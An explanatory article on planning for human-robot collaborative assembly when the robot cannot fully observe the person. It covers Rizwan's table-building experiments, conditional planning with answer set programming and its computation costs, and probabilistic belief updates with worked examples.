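# Human-robot collaborative assembly: planning and safety when the robot cannot fully observe what the person is doing

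## What the robot does not know about the person beside it

In human-robot collaborative assembly, a person and a robot build a product by working on the same parts in the same place at the same time. The robot contributes precision and strength, and the person contributes dexterity and judgement. The robot has to keep track of the person as well as the product, but its camera gives only an imperfect view of the person's hands and cannot show what the person plans to do.

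Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences, because a fast, heavy arm can injure anyone within its reach. A collaborative robot, or cobot, is designed to work close to people without a fence. J. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin of Northwestern University invented cobots in 1996. In their first machines, the worker pushed the load and the cobot only steered it. Today's cobots move under their own power, so it matters what they can detect about the worker.

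Factories remove the fence around a robot mostly for economic reasons. *How robots work alongside humans*, from the industry's association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), recommends collaborative robots (cobots) to companies that make small batches, change their products constantly or have no engineers of their own. Cobots carry lighter loads and move more slowly than conventional industrial robots. They made up 10.5% of the 541,302 industrial robots that factories installed in 2023. Total installations rose to more than 600,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *Press Releases* (2026). Sometimes the job rules out a fence. DGUV's *Collaborative robots (COBOTS)*, from the German accident insurers, describes a robot that lifts and positions a heavy workpiece while a worker welds light iron hooks to it.

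A person and a robot with no fence between them do not necessarily work together. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, distinguishes three cases. In coexistence, they share a space but no task, as when a worker passes a mail robot in a corridor. In cooperation, they share a goal but do separate jobs. In collaboration, they divide the subtasks of one job and may lift the same object together. A large share of the cobots now in use do not collaborate in this strict sense. The robot's incomplete view of the person therefore matters most in a kind of work that is still uncommon, though the industry expects it to spread.

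### A table top, four legs and a sharp nail

In the master's thesis *A Formal Approach to Human Robot Collaborative Assembly Planning under Uncertainty*, from Sabancı University in Istanbul, Rizwan (2019) had 25 volunteers build a small table with a Baxter, a two-armed collaborative robot from Rethink Robotics. None of the volunteers had worked with a robot before. Person and robot faced each other across a workbench, which had one region for the robot only, one for the person only, and a shared region between them.

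Legs 1 and 2 were on the robot's side, and legs 3 and 4 were on the person's. The table top was in the shared region, next to a stamp for printing the company's logo on it. Three of the four feet were already attached to their legs. The last foot, which had a sharp nail, was on the robot's side. Nobody assigned roles beforehand, and the volunteers were not allowed to assemble two legs in a row, so neither side could do the whole job alone.

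The robot can learn a good deal from the layout, such as that leg 4 is out of its reach and that the person should not touch the foot. But it cannot tell from the layout alone where the person's hands are, because the regions are only lines on a bench and did not keep hands out. In sessions where the robot did not speak, and so could not warn anyone, participants reached for the sharp object 60% of the time.

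### Four questions about one leg

Suppose leg 1 is in place and the robot is holding the table top with its left gripper. Across the bench, the person picks up leg 3. The robot's next action should depend on whether the person is holding anything, which part it is, whether and where the person is attaching it, and what the person intends to do next.

Rizwan's model has a fluent for each of these. A fluent is a fact about the world that can change over time. "Leg 1 is attached to the table top" is a fluent, and so is "the left gripper is holding the table top". Both of these are fully observable in the model, which means that the robot always has their current value, because its own actions set them. A fluent is partially observable if the robot may lack its value until it looks or asks. (To say that a robot "knows" a fact means no more than this: its planning program has a value for that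 fact and can use it.)

| Question | Fluent in Rizwan's model | How the robot can get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the person holding anything? | the person is holding something | look at the hand |
| Which part? | the person is holding leg 3 | look at the part |
| Is the person attaching it, and where? | the person is attaching leg 3 to the top at slot 2 | look at the part and the slot |
| What does the person intend? | the person wants to attach leg 3 to the top | ask, or guess from what the person does |

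Holding means that a part is in the person's hand; for simplicity, the model allows only one part at a time. Attaching means that the person is joining that part to another at a particular connection point. An intention is what the person means to do next, regardless of what their hands are doing now. These distinctions affect what the robot can do. If the person is only holding leg 3, slot 2 is still free. Once they have begun to attach the leg there, the robot should keep the top still and choose another slot for its own leg.

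Facts about the person also go out of date faster than facts about the table. In Rizwan's model, a leg that the robot has attached stays attached from one time step to the next unless something changes it. The model applies no such rule to what the person is holding or wants, since these can change at any moment. Looking at the person's hand therefore tells the robot only what they are holding at that time.

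When the robot senses that the person has attached leg 3 at slot 2, it records the leg as part of the table from then on. If it misses the event, it is wrong about the table as well as the person, and it may later bring leg 2 to a slot that is already full.

### Why a camera can see a hand but not an intention

A well-placed sensor can detect whether a person is holding a part, which part it is, and whether they have attached it, because all three are physical. Rizwan put a camera on a stand near the volunteer to detect them. *Human Robot Collaborative Assembly Planning* (Rizwan, Patoglu and Erdem, 2020) reports a version of the experiment in which every object carried a printed QR code, and the experimenters told the volunteer to stay in the camera's view and not to cover the codes.

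*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes the ordinary situation, in which the robot never observes the person's state directly and has only sensor readings that may be noisy or incomplete. Even a correct reading may not settle what the person is doing. In *Robust Assembly State Reasoning from Action Recognition for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Fant-Male and Pieters (2026) used recordings of people assembling IKEA furniture. Assembling the coffee table begins with picking up a leg and spinning it into place, repeated for all four legs. A program that recognises "spinning a leg" with perfect accuracy has still not established which of the four legs it is. Better sensing, or a better memory of the earlier steps, can close this gap, because the person is spinning one particular leg in plain view.

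The robot cannot directly observe what the person intends to do. A person who has just picked up leg 3 may be about to attach it at slot 2 or slot 3, pass it across the bench, or move it out of the way. These all look the same at that instant, and a sharper camera would not help because the movements that would distinguish them have not happened yet. *Integrating Field of View in Human-Aware Collaborative Planning* (2025), which considers a robot that cooks with a person, likewise treats the person's position, orientation and held object as observable and their intended subtask as unobservable.

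A robot can often infer a person's intention from what it sees. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on recordings of people working together, with camera images as the main input. In one task, the person assembled a miniature chair and could begin with either the seat or the back, which take different bolts and tools. The robot had to fetch the right ones without being told. One of the two models tested completed every step in all ten trials, while the other managed only one of the two orders. But the chair offered just two options, and the person began work on one side before the robot had to choose. Xu and colleagues state that their method assumes the current observation contains enough information to identify the relevant intention.

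The robot cannot tell which plan a worker is following while the steps so far fit more than one. *Towards Intention Recognition for Robotic Assistants Through Online POMDP Planning* (Saborío and Hertzberg, 2024) gives the example of two products that consist of almost the same parts but need different tools. If the robot is busy elsewhere when the worker picks up the one part that differs, everything else it sees fits both products. People also change their minds, which makes a previously correct inference wrong.

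### Looking, asking and acting

When the robot is holding the table top and the person is holding leg 3, the robot can take three kinds of action. An actuation action, such as gripping, attaching or releasing a part, changes the world. A sensing action, such as checking whether the person's hand is empty, changes only what the robot knows. A communication action is an utterance, such as a question, request, offer or warning, that the robot plans like any other action.

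For planning, the robot's actions differ in whether it can predict their results. Rizwan and colleagues treat actuation actions as certain, so if the robot attaches a leg, the plan assumes the leg is attached. The results of sensing and communication are uncertain. The robot uses sensing when it is unsure what the person is doing, and communication when it is unsure what the person intends. In the leg 3 example, the robot checks whether the person's hand is empty, then which part is in it. Checking for the part first would make the plan larger and slower to compute. If the person is holding a leg that fits the top, the robot asks whether they want to join the two. If they do, it lets them go ahead, and otherwise it asks them to put the leg down.

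Alternatively, the robot can carry on until something does not fit and then replan, which means computing a new plan during the work. Suppose the robot planned to fetch leg 2 and put it in slot 2, but the person has just put leg 3 there. The plan is useless from that step on. Replanning interrupts the work little if the planner is fast, but this one was slow enough to keep a person waiting. Rizwan and colleagues estimated that a new plan would take around three minutes for one of their smallest problems. In the thesis, Rizwan estimated about half a minute for a different problem.

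### Two ways to be wrong about a hand

The robot may fail to notice that the person is holding a part, such as leg 3. It then treats both the leg and the slot the person is heading for as available, and may reach for either one. In Rizwan's model, the robot can ask "do you want to attach this?" only after it has sensed the part in the person's hand, so it can't use this question to correct the mistake. According to EU-OSHA's guidance, contention between person and robot is most frequent when both go for the same object. The stamp in the shared region was one such object, and in the sessions without speech, a quarter of the participants reached it at the same time as the robot.

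The robot may also mistake a free person for a busy one. The model doesn't let it ask for help while the person is holding something, which is considerate if the robot is right about that. If it is wrong and the next leg it needs is out of reach, it can neither fetch the leg nor ask for it. The person sees that the robot isn't moving, assumes it is about to, and waits as well.

A similar wait occurred in Rizwan's sessions without speech, though for a different reason. The robot could not reach the last leg and had no way to say so, and 30% of the time the participants waited so long that the task appeared to be left unfinished. On average, neither side did anything for 1.5 minutes of a session of about 5.6 minutes, compared with 0.4 minutes of about 4.1 with speech. These figures measure the time lost to mutual waiting, not how often a misread hand causes it.

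A designer can trade one error for the other. A robot that counts a hand as full on slight evidence will seldom reach into someone's way but will often stand idle. *DECAF* (Giacomuzzo, Terreran and colleagues, 2024) takes this cautious approach with a robot that helps assemble a chair. The robot must stay idle until it detects what the person is doing. Xu and colleagues' robots made the opposite error, sometimes handing over an object before the person had reached out for it. The policy had learned to set off early because a single stretch of robot movement in the training recordings could begin while the person was still working and end in the handover.

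A collision can injure the worker, whereas an unnecessary pause wastes time, so there is reason to favour pausing when the robot is unsure. But a robot that pauses at every doubt loses much of its usefulness, and a good deal of research has tried to reduce unnecessary pauses without making collisions more likely.

### Four answers, and where they disagree

Before work starts, Rizwan and colleagues compute a conditional plan, a tree of actions with a branch for every possible result of looking and asking. Saborío and Hertzberg have the robot keep a belief, a probability for each thing the person might be doing, and choose the action with the best expected outcome. Giacomuzzo and colleagues treat the person as someone the robot cannot control, and choose the robot's next action again whenever the person starts something, finishes it or changes their mind. The ISO 10218 international safety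 standards for industrial robots set limits on speed, distance and force that are meant to protect the person even when the robot is wrong about what the person is doing.

A designer can combine these approaches, and the safety limits apply whichever planner the robot uses. The disagreements are about how far each can be relied on. The first is whether to trust sensor readings. A tree that branches on "holding" or "not holding" treats each reading as true, while a belief allows for errors, and the better choice depends on how reliably cameras and other sensors distinguish holding from attaching. The second is whether the robot should resolve its uncertainty by watching or by asking, since a question interrupts the person and a guess may be wrong. The third is which failures can still occur with planning, sensing and physical limits all in place, when a person and a moving arm reach into the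 same half-metre of bench.

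## Planning in advance for every result of looking and asking

Before assembly starts, a computer can work out what the robot should do after everything it might see or hear. Rizwan and colleagues did this for the table. Their planner takes a description of the parts, where they lie, what the person and the robot can each do, and what counts as a finished table. From this it computes the whole conditional plan, so during the work the robot only has to follow the branch that fits each result.

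*Reasoning and Planning with Sensing Actions, Incomplete Information, and Static Causal Laws* (Tu, Son and Baral, 2006) gives an example in which a fixed list of actions is not enough. A security robot has to make sure that a window is locked. It has the information that the window is shut, but no information about whether it is locked. Flipping the catch locks an unlocked window and unlocks a locked one, so the robot has to check the window first and flip the catch only if the window is unlocked.

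Planning in advance had several advantages for a system built in 2019. The person does not wait for the robot to compute a plan, because the plan already exists. The designer can write rules about people, such as never asking them to attach a sharp part, and the planner applies these rules on every branch. The robot speaks when the situation calls for it, whereas an earlier planner that Rizwan and colleagues discuss negotiated with the person at every step over who would do what. Each question follows from a rule, so the robot can explain why it is asking, for example because it cannot reach the leg.

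The problem was also harder than the ones that earlier talking robots had faced, because a person at the workbench attaches legs and so changes what the robot has to keep track of. A robot bartender, for instance, had planned its questions in a similar way to find out what customers wanted to drink, but the customers did not change anything it had to track.

### Describing the table to a solver

In answer set programming, the programmer describes a problem as a set of rules. A general-purpose program called a solver then looks for an answer set, which is a collection of facts that satisfies all the rules. In planning, these facts include what the robot does at each time step, so an answer set contains a plan.

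Rules read from right to left. This one gives the effect of gripping a part:

`holding(m, p, t) ← hold(m, p, t−1)`

If gripper *m* takes hold of part *p* at one time step, it is holding *p* at the next. A rule with nothing to the left of the arrow excludes a situation:

`← hold(m, p, t), not free(m, t)`

No plan may have a busy gripper take hold of a part. Other rules let the solver choose, for example, whether to include a sensing action at a given step. Weak constraints each penalize something undesirable, and the solver prefers the plan with the smallest total penalty.

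The language also has two kinds of "not", one for facts known to be false and one for facts not known to be true. A planner for shared work needs both, because the robot should act differently when it knows the person is not holding leg 3 than when it has not looked yet.

The goal is also a description. Rizwan first tested the method on a robot working alone to build a table, with up to ten legs of different lengths and colours on the bench. The goal specified the kinds of parts and where they connect, and a further rule required legs of equal height. The planner chose which legs to use.

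Logic alone can produce a plan that the robot's arm cannot carry out. When a plan has the robot reach for a part, the solver therefore runs a feasibility check by calling a motion planner, a separate program that searches for a collision-free path for the arm and returns true or false. Combining logic with such checks is called hybrid planning.

### Growing the tree one branch at a time

The planner HCP-ASP (hybrid conditional planning with answer set programming) builds the tree. *Hybrid Conditional Planning using Answer Set Programming* (Yalciner, Nouman and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with a robot that sets a kitchen table without knowing where all the dishes are or whether they are clean. In one of the paper's examples, the robots could carry out every branch of a plan computed with feasibility checks, but no branch of a plan computed without them.

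HCP-ASP begins by computing one branch. It uses the solver to search for a plan one step long, then two steps, and so on, until a plan reaches the goal. Where this plan contains a sensing action, the solver picks the result itself. Because the search stops at the shortest plan, the solver tends to pick convenient results, such as the person's hand being empty or the person saying yes.

HCP-ASP then goes back along the branch and, at each sensing action, creates a new planning problem for every result the solver did not pick. Each problem starts from what the robot would know at that point, and its first step is the same sensing action with that result. HCP-ASP joins the new plan to the tree at that action. If the new plan contains further sensing actions, they create further problems, and the process continues until none are left.

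These problems do not depend on each other, so a computer with many processors can work on several at once. Yalciner and colleagues ran up to 20 in parallel.

Different branches often lead to the same situation. For example, the table ends up the same whether the person attaches leg 3 before or after the robot attaches leg 2. HCP-ASP therefore stores each situation with the subtree that follows. When another branch reaches a stored situation, HCP-ASP links that branch to the existing subtree instead of computing a new one.

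The designer can also mark differences that no longer matter. In a test problem about sorting balls into bins by colour, a ball's colour stops mattering once the ball is in a bin. HCP-ASP stored the 805,768-node tree for one ball problem as a graph of 32,593 nodes, and the 1,242,179-node tree for a maze with hidden doors as a graph of 776 nodes.

Plans can be joined end to end in this way only if no action has delayed effects, such as glue that sets several steps later, and no rule applies to the plan as a whole. For example, if the robot may ask at most five questions, the first part of a branch and the part joined to it might each contain three, so that each part obeys the limit but the whole branch breaks it. Yalciner and colleagues point out that computing every branch from the start removes both conditions but makes the planning problems longer.

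HCP-ASP compared well with other planners of its time, though it was not always the fastest. An earlier planner by Tu and colleagues, which computed the whole tree in a single call to the solver, took 5,807 seconds on a standard puzzle with 17 packages. HCP-ASP took one second. DNFct was three to six times faster than HCP-ASP on the four largest ball-sorting problems that both solved, but it cannot check whether an arm can reach an object, which a robot at a workbench needs to do.

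### What the robot can look for

In the rules, the three fluents for what the person is physically doing are written `humanHolding(t)`, `humanHoldingPart(p, t)` and `humanAttaching(p, p′, c, t)`. Here *p* is the part in the person's hand, *p′* is the part they are joining it to, *c* is the connection point and *t* is the time step. Four sensing actions supply the fluents' values.

| Sensing action | Possible results | When the robot uses it |
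|---|---|---|
| `humanHolding` | yes or no | whenever it needs to know if the hand is full |
| `humanHoldingWhichPart` | exactly one of the parts | only after sensing that the person is holding something |
| `humanUnholding(p)` | the person still has *p*, or does not | after asking the person to put *p* down |
| `humanAttachingWhere(p, p′)` | exactly one free connection point on *p′* | in the thesis, only after asking the person to attach *p* to *p′* |

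In the rules, a sensing action produces a reading, and the reading sets the fluent:

`humanHolding(t) ← sensed(humanHolding, t)`

The rule for the part in the person's hand uses the number 1 on each side of a list to mean "exactly one of these":

`1{sensed(humanHoldingPart(p), t) : parts(p)}1 ← sense(humanHoldingWhichPart, t−1)`

Checking whether the person's hand is full before checking which part it holds keeps the tree small. If there are eight parts on the bench, the first check has only two results, while checking directly for the part has nine, counting "none". The simpler check saves work wherever the robot only needs a yes or no. Before asking for help, for instance, the robot only needs to establish that the person's hand is empty. With three such checks in a plan, the simple check gives at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of results, compared with up to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 for the direct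 check, before HCP-ASP merges any of them. Doing the simpler check first does not reduce the number of parts the person might be holding, and it makes some branches a step longer.

### What the robot can say

Rizwan and colleagues give the robot five communication actions for the table:

- It can ask whether the person wants to attach one part to another.
- It can ask for help with attaching a part.
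- It can offer help with attaching a part.
- It can request that the person put a part down.
- It can request that the person attach a part.

The two questions and the offer each have a yes branch and a no branch, because the robot cannot predict the answer. After either of the two requests, the model records that the robot has made the request, and the plan continues without branching.

Further rules keep the robot from saying things that make no sense, such as asking whether the person wants to join two parts that do not fit together or asking for help with a dangerous part. The thesis also describes settings for safety and verbosity. On the highest safety setting, the robot may offer to take over a dangerous part, and on a high verbosity setting, it explains its requests.

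Asking for help required a change to the feasibility check. When a robot works alone, reachability is a hard constraint, so the planner rejects any plan in which the robot grips a part it cannot reach. At the shared bench, the same rule would remove the action, and the robot could never use the failed check as a reason to ask someone else. Rizwan and colleagues therefore made reachability a weak constraint. The planner penalizes a plan each time it relies on a part the robot cannot reach, so it avoids such plans if it can. If it cannot, the robot may ask for help with a part, but only if neither of its arms can reach the part and the task is safe for the person.

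### Leg 3 on its way through the tree

In the earlier example, leg 1 is in slot 1 and the person has just picked up leg 3. Applied to this moment, the rules give a piece of tree roughly like this:

- The robot checks whether the person is holding anything.
  - If not, it picks up leg 2 and attaches it.
  - If so, it checks which part they are holding.
    - If it is leg 3 or leg 4, the robot asks whether they want to attach it to the top.
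      - If they say yes, it asks them to go ahead and checks which slot they use.
      - If they say no, it asks them to put the leg down and checks that they have.
    - If it is the foot with the nail, the robot offers to attach it, provided the safety setting is high enough.
    - If it is something that has nothing to do with the robot's task, the robot carries on without speaking.

In this case, the robot senses that the person is holding something, then that it is leg 3. The person says yes to the question, and the robot asks them to attach the leg. Slots 2, 3 and 4 are free, so the next check has three branches. If the person uses slot 2, the robot records that leg 3 is there and attaches leg 2 at slot 3 or 4.

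That leaves leg 4, which neither of the robot's arms can reach. The robot checks that the person's hand is empty and asks for help. If the person agrees, the robot asks them to attach the leg, checks that they have done so, and thanks them.

The published descriptions barely cover what happens if the person refuses. In the thesis's sample dialogues, the person always agrees. If the person refuses to attach leg 4, which the robot cannot attach by itself, the only plan left is to ask again and count on a different answer. No planner can guarantee a finished table in this case, so the guarantee that every branch ends in success depends on the person being willing to do their part.

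### What the tree costs to compute

Rizwan and colleagues measured how much computation planning took on 15 versions of the table problem, using a server with 12 processor cores. The basic problem had a table top, a foot with a sharp nail, and two loose legs, one that only the robot could reach and one that only the person could reach. Three series of five problems increased the number of parts that were unsafe for the person, that only the person could reach, or that only the robot could reach. The table gives the smallest and largest problem in each series. Decision nodes are the points where the tree splits.

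| Instance | Parts | Decision nodes | All nodes | Total time (seconds) | Feasibility checks (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 unsafe for the person | 104 | 346 | 588 | 31 |
| 5 | 6 unsafe for the person | 511 | 1,123 | 5,873 | 59 |
| 6 | 2 that only the person can reach | 133 | 367 | 657 | 41 |
| 10 | 6 that only the person can reach | 659 | 1,534 | 6,389 | 61 |
| 11 | 2 that only the robot can reach | 78 | 249 | 422 | 38 |
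| 15 | 6 that only the robot can reach | 399 | 509 | 1,090 | 46 |

In the first two series, going from two parts to six increased computation time about tenfold, from around 10 minutes to more than an hour and a half, or by a factor of about 1.8 for each added part. If the trend continued, a problem with ten unsafe parts would take about 16 hours. Parts that only the robot can reach add much less time, because the robot can deal with them without talking to anyone. Almost all of the time goes into the logic, and the feasibility checks never took much more than a minute.

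Including a person makes planning much slower. In the thesis, a 487-node plan for the robot working alone took 123 seconds to compute, while a 523-node plan for working with a person took 1,520 seconds on the same kind of server. The plans also contain a lot of talking, with utterances making up 21 of the 42 actions on the longest branch for instance 5.

A factory only has to compute the tree once for each product and layout. A tree that took 100 minutes to compute works for every table built afterwards, as long as the parts start in the same places. Planning in advance therefore suits long production runs better than the small, frequently changing batches for which the industry recommends cobots.

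#### Two figures that do not add up

The 2020 paper lists the plan for instance 1 at 246 nodes in its text but 346 in its table. One of these numbers is probably a misprint, and nothing else depends on the difference.

The other inconsistency concerns the main argument for planning in advance. Rizwan and colleagues estimate that a new plan takes around three minutes, by dividing the total computing time for instance 1 by the number of leaves (the ends of branches). But 588 seconds divided by 17 leaves is about 35 seconds. The same calculation in the thesis, 1,520 seconds over 48 leaves, gives about 32 seconds, which matches the half a minute that Rizwan reports there. Rizwan and colleagues do not explain the difference. Possibly the table gives elapsed time, while the three-minute figure adds up the time of several processors working in parallel.

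The number of leaves is in any case a poor guide to how long one replan would take. A tree with 104 nodes that each split at least two ways must have at least 105 leaves, so a count of 17 is possible only if many branches merge, as HCP-ASP allows. The session could then go in far more than 17 different ways, so neither 35 seconds nor three minutes is a good estimate of the time for one replan. Either delay would still be too long for someone standing at a bench holding a part, so the case for planning in advance holds for a planner of this speed.

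#### How hard the problem is in general

The group's papers also differ on how hard conditional planning is in theory. Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the problem. Ordinary planning, with full information and plans of moderate length, is NP-complete, which means that finding a plan can be very slow but checking one is quick. When some facts are hidden, the plan must work whatever they turn out to be, which puts the problem in a class called Σ₂ᴾ that researchers believe is harder. In the still harder class PSPACE, a problem can alternate between choices and unknown results for a number of rounds that grows with its size.

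*Complexity and approximation studies of finding polynomially bounded length plans*, by Baral, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), shows that conditional planning is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if there is a fixed limit both on the number of sensing actions and on how many facts each one reveals. It gives PSPACE-complete for plans with no such limit. Yalciner and colleagues incorrectly state that the problem is PSPACE-complete even if the number of sensing actions is limited. A later paper by Rizwan and colleagues, citing the same earlier work as Yalciner and colleagues, correctly gives Σ₂ᴾ-complete for the limited case.

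In both cases, with every known method, the worst-case time to plan the table's assembly grows very fast as parts are added, so a faster computer allows only a few more parts. A fixed limit on how many times the robot has to look or ask makes the problem easier in theory.

Tu and colleagues' planner reduces the difficulty by approximating. It tracks only the facts that hold in every possible state of the world, rather than each state separately. This brings the problem's complexity back down to NP-complete, but the planner can miss plans that exist. Tu and colleagues report that this was not much of a problem in standard tests.

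### What the guarantee assumes

For every result in the model, the tree is guaranteed to contain a next action that leads towards a finished table. This guarantee applies at the workbench only to the extent that the model's assumptions are true there.

The plan assumes that the robot's own actions will succeed, so it has no branch for a leg that slips out of the gripper. The feasibility checks also use approximate positions. In the thesis, the motion planner assumes that each part lies at the centre of its region of the bench, so a leg at the edge may be out of reach even though the check returned true.

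There is no branch for a wrong reading either, and small error rates add up over a long branch. The longest branch for instance 5 has seven sensing actions and 15 questions or offers that need an answer, or 22 results in all. If errors were independent, all 22 results would be correct about 80% of the time if each were 99% reliable, but only about a third of the time if each were 95% reliable. Most sessions would follow shorter branches, and printed codes on the volunteers' parts made recognition easier, but a factory would need very reliable sensing to rely on the guarantee.

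The plan has no branch for someone who picks up legs 3 and 4 at once, because the model allows the person only one part at a time. The check for which part they are holding must return exactly one part, so the robot will treat the other leg as still on the bench.

The model also assumes that the person is cooperative and does what the robot asks, which Rizwan gives as the reason requests need no answer. The check for where the person is attaching a leg must likewise return exactly one slot, so it has no result for a person who said yes and then put the leg down to answer the phone.

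#### The leg that nobody asked for

The thesis adds the condition that the robot can check for attaching only after it has requested the attachment. The 2020 paper does not repeat this condition. Where the condition applies, the robot can be wrong even if its camera never makes a mistake.

Suppose the person picks up leg 3 and attaches it at slot 2 while the robot is busy with something else. When the robot next looks, it correctly sees that the person's hand is empty. But the robot never asked for leg 3, so it does not check whether the person has attached it, and its record still has leg 3 on the bench and slot 2 free. It may then ask the person for help with a leg that is already in place.

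A person who works quickly and takes the initiative is more likely to get out of step with the robot than one who waits for instructions.

#### One misreading, recorded for good

A wrong reading about attaching does more lasting damage than a wrong reading about holding. If the robot misreads what the person is holding, the next look can correct it. But this rule copies a sensed attachment into the permanent record of the product:

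`attached(p, p′, c′, t) ← attachedH(p, p′, c′, t)`

Here `attachedH` is the thesis's name for an attachment by the person.

Suppose the person attaches leg 3 at slot 3, but the robot reads the slot as slot 2. The robot then wrongly records slot 2 as full and slot 3 as empty. Another rule allows only one part at each connection point, so the planner will never send a leg to slot 2. It may send a leg to slot 3, which already has one. The model assumes the robot always knows what is attached to the table. The robot's four sensing actions therefore only gather information about the person, so no later step in the tree can reveal the mistake.

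In the worst case, the robot records an attachment that never happened. It can then reach the end of a branch and stop with four legs on record when the table has only three.

A designer could fix this within the same method by adding a check on each slot, just as Rizwan's robot already checks the shape and colour of parts when it works alone. But each new check splits the tree again, and planning already takes a long time. The designer has to choose between a tree built on the assumption that the readings are correct and one that takes much longer to compute.

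### When the work leaves the tree

The approach needs a way to notice when the work no longer matches any branch, and the Sabancı group turned to this next. Çoruhlu, Erdem and Patoğlu (2022), in *Explainable robotic plan execution monitoring under partial observability*, note that a successful plan does not guarantee a successful result, because outside events, a change of goal or a broken robot part can make the world differ from what the plan predicts. They argue that robots should monitor their plans as they carry them out so that they can recover by themselves. Çoruhlu's (2021) dissertation of the same title combines this monitoring with diagnosis (working out what went wrong), replanning and explanations.

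Monitoring would address the tree's most serious weakness. In the example above, the robot brings leg 2 to slot 3 and finds the slot full, and the tree has no branch for this. A monitor would detect that the observed table differs from the recorded one. Diagnosis would then look for an explanation that fits everything the robot has observed, such as that the person attached leg 3 at slot 3 and the earlier reading was wrong. The robot could then correct its record and replan.

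A monitor can detect an error only once the robot observes something that contradicts the plan, which may be several steps too late when the robot sees only part of what is happening. The person also has to wait while the robot computes a new plan, a delay the tree was supposed to avoid. However, a single repair needs only one new branch, so the wait should be much shorter than the time needed to compute a whole tree.

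Members of the group have also used the same combination of rules and feasibility checks to plan construction tasks. Other researchers have built assembly planners that assign probabilities to what the worker may intend, or that revise the plan during assembly. These planners do some of their computing during the work, but the designer does not have to list every possible result in advance or treat every reading as true.

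## Keeping probabilities over what the person is doing

HCP-ASP treats every sensor reading as fact, even though some will be wrong. A planner can instead treat a reading as evidence that makes some possibilities more likely and others less likely. The robot then keeps a belief, which is a probability for each thing the person might be doing, and updates it after every observation.

The main argument for keeping probabilities is that a collision does much more harm than an unnecessary pause, so the robot should require more evidence to reach than to wait. A yes-or-no estimate of what the person is doing does not let the robot set that higher threshold, and it does not distinguish a clear view of the hand from a glimpse between two fingers.

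Probabilities also let a later observation correct an earlier one. In the earlier example of the misread slot, a robot that keeps probabilities might give slot 2 a probability of 0.9 and slot 3, where the leg really is, a probability of 0.1. When its gripper then meets a leg in slot 3, the probability for slot 3 rises to nearly 1, and the planner continues with the updated probabilities. The robot can update its probabilities for the person's intentions in the same way. No camera can show intentions, but each part the person picks up changes the probabilities of what they are building.

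### The parts of the model

The standard model for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the robot's action. Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, define it by these parts, together with a starting belief:

| Part | Meaning | Example at the bench |
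|---|---|---|
| States *S* | the ways the world might be | the person is attaching leg 3, or only holding it |
| Actions *A* | what the robot can do | look, move in, wait |
| Observations *Ω* | what the sensors can return | "attaching", "not attaching" |
| Transition probabilities *T(s, a, s′)* | the chance that state *s* becomes *s′* after action *a* | how often a person who is holding a leg starts to attach it in the next second |
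| Observation probabilities *O(s′, a, o)* | the chance of observation *o* if the state is now *s′* | how often the camera misses an attachment |
| Rewards *R(s, a)* | how good or bad it is to do *a* in state *s* | a penalty for moving in on someone who is attaching |
| Discount *γ* | a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less | a table finished now is worth more than one finished later |

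After each action and observation, the robot computes its new belief *b′* from the old belief *b* with Bayes' rule:

`b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ η`

The sum carries the old belief forward in time, allowing for what the person may have done since the last observation. The factor *O* then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation and less to those that do not. Dividing by *η*, the total probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

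The planner chooses the action with the highest expected total reward:

`V(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ η(o) V(b′) ]`

Here *R(b, a)* is the reward averaged over the belief, and the second term is the value of acting well after each possible observation. Because of that term, looking can be the best action even though it brings no reward by itself.

### One leg and two looks

Suppose the person has leg 3 at slot 2, and the robot is planning to bring leg 2 to the slot beside it. The numbers here are invented. The robot starts with a probability of 0.6 that the person is attaching the leg and 0.4 that they are only holding it. The camera's program returns "attaching" with probability 0.8 if the person is attaching the leg and 0.1 if they are only holding it.

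Suppose the person is attaching in 60 of 100 such moments and holding in the other 40. The program returns "not attaching" in 12 of the 60 and 36 of the 40, so 12 of its 48 "not attaching" reports are wrong. One such report therefore lowers the chance that the person is attaching from 0.6 to 12/48, or 0.25. If the program looks again and its errors are independent, it returns "not attaching" a second time in, on average, 2.4 of the 12 cases and 32.4 of the 36, which lowers the chance to 2.4/34.8, or about 0.07.

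Moving in earns −10 if the person is attaching and +2 if they are not, and waiting earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the person is attaching, moving in earns 2 − 12*p* on average, which is positive only when *p* is below one in six. This average is −1 after one report, so the robot should wait, and about 1.2 after two, so it should then move in.

Looking also takes time. A sensible policy is to look once and give up if the result is "attaching". Otherwise, the robot looks again and moves in only if the second result is also "not attaching".

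| Policy, over 100 moments | Looks | Times the robot moves in | Times it moves in on someone attaching | Total reward before the cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trust the first report | 100 | 48 | 12 | −48 |
| Require two reports, with independent errors | 148 | 34.8 | 2.4 | +40.8 |
| Require two reports, when the second repeats the first | 148 | 48 | 12 | −48 |

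The two-look policy earns 40.8 from 148 looks, so it is worthwhile if each look reduces that total by less than about 0.28. A planner that acts on the first report does worse than a robot that never moves. A single look would be worthless because the robot would wait whatever the result was. A planner that considered only the next observation would therefore never start looking, and it must plan two looks ahead to find any value in doing so.

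Lauri and colleagues illustrate the same principle with a standard puzzle. An agent faces two doors, one with a treasure worth 10 behind it and the other with a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the door that seems safe loses 6.5 on average after one report, but gains about 6.7 after two reports that agree.

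#### When the second look repeats the first

The last row of the table describes a blocked view. If the person's forearm hides the slot, a second picture from the same camera shows the same forearm, and the program makes the same mistake. The second report adds nothing, so the true chance stays at 0.25, but a robot that assumes independent errors computes 0.07 and moves in.

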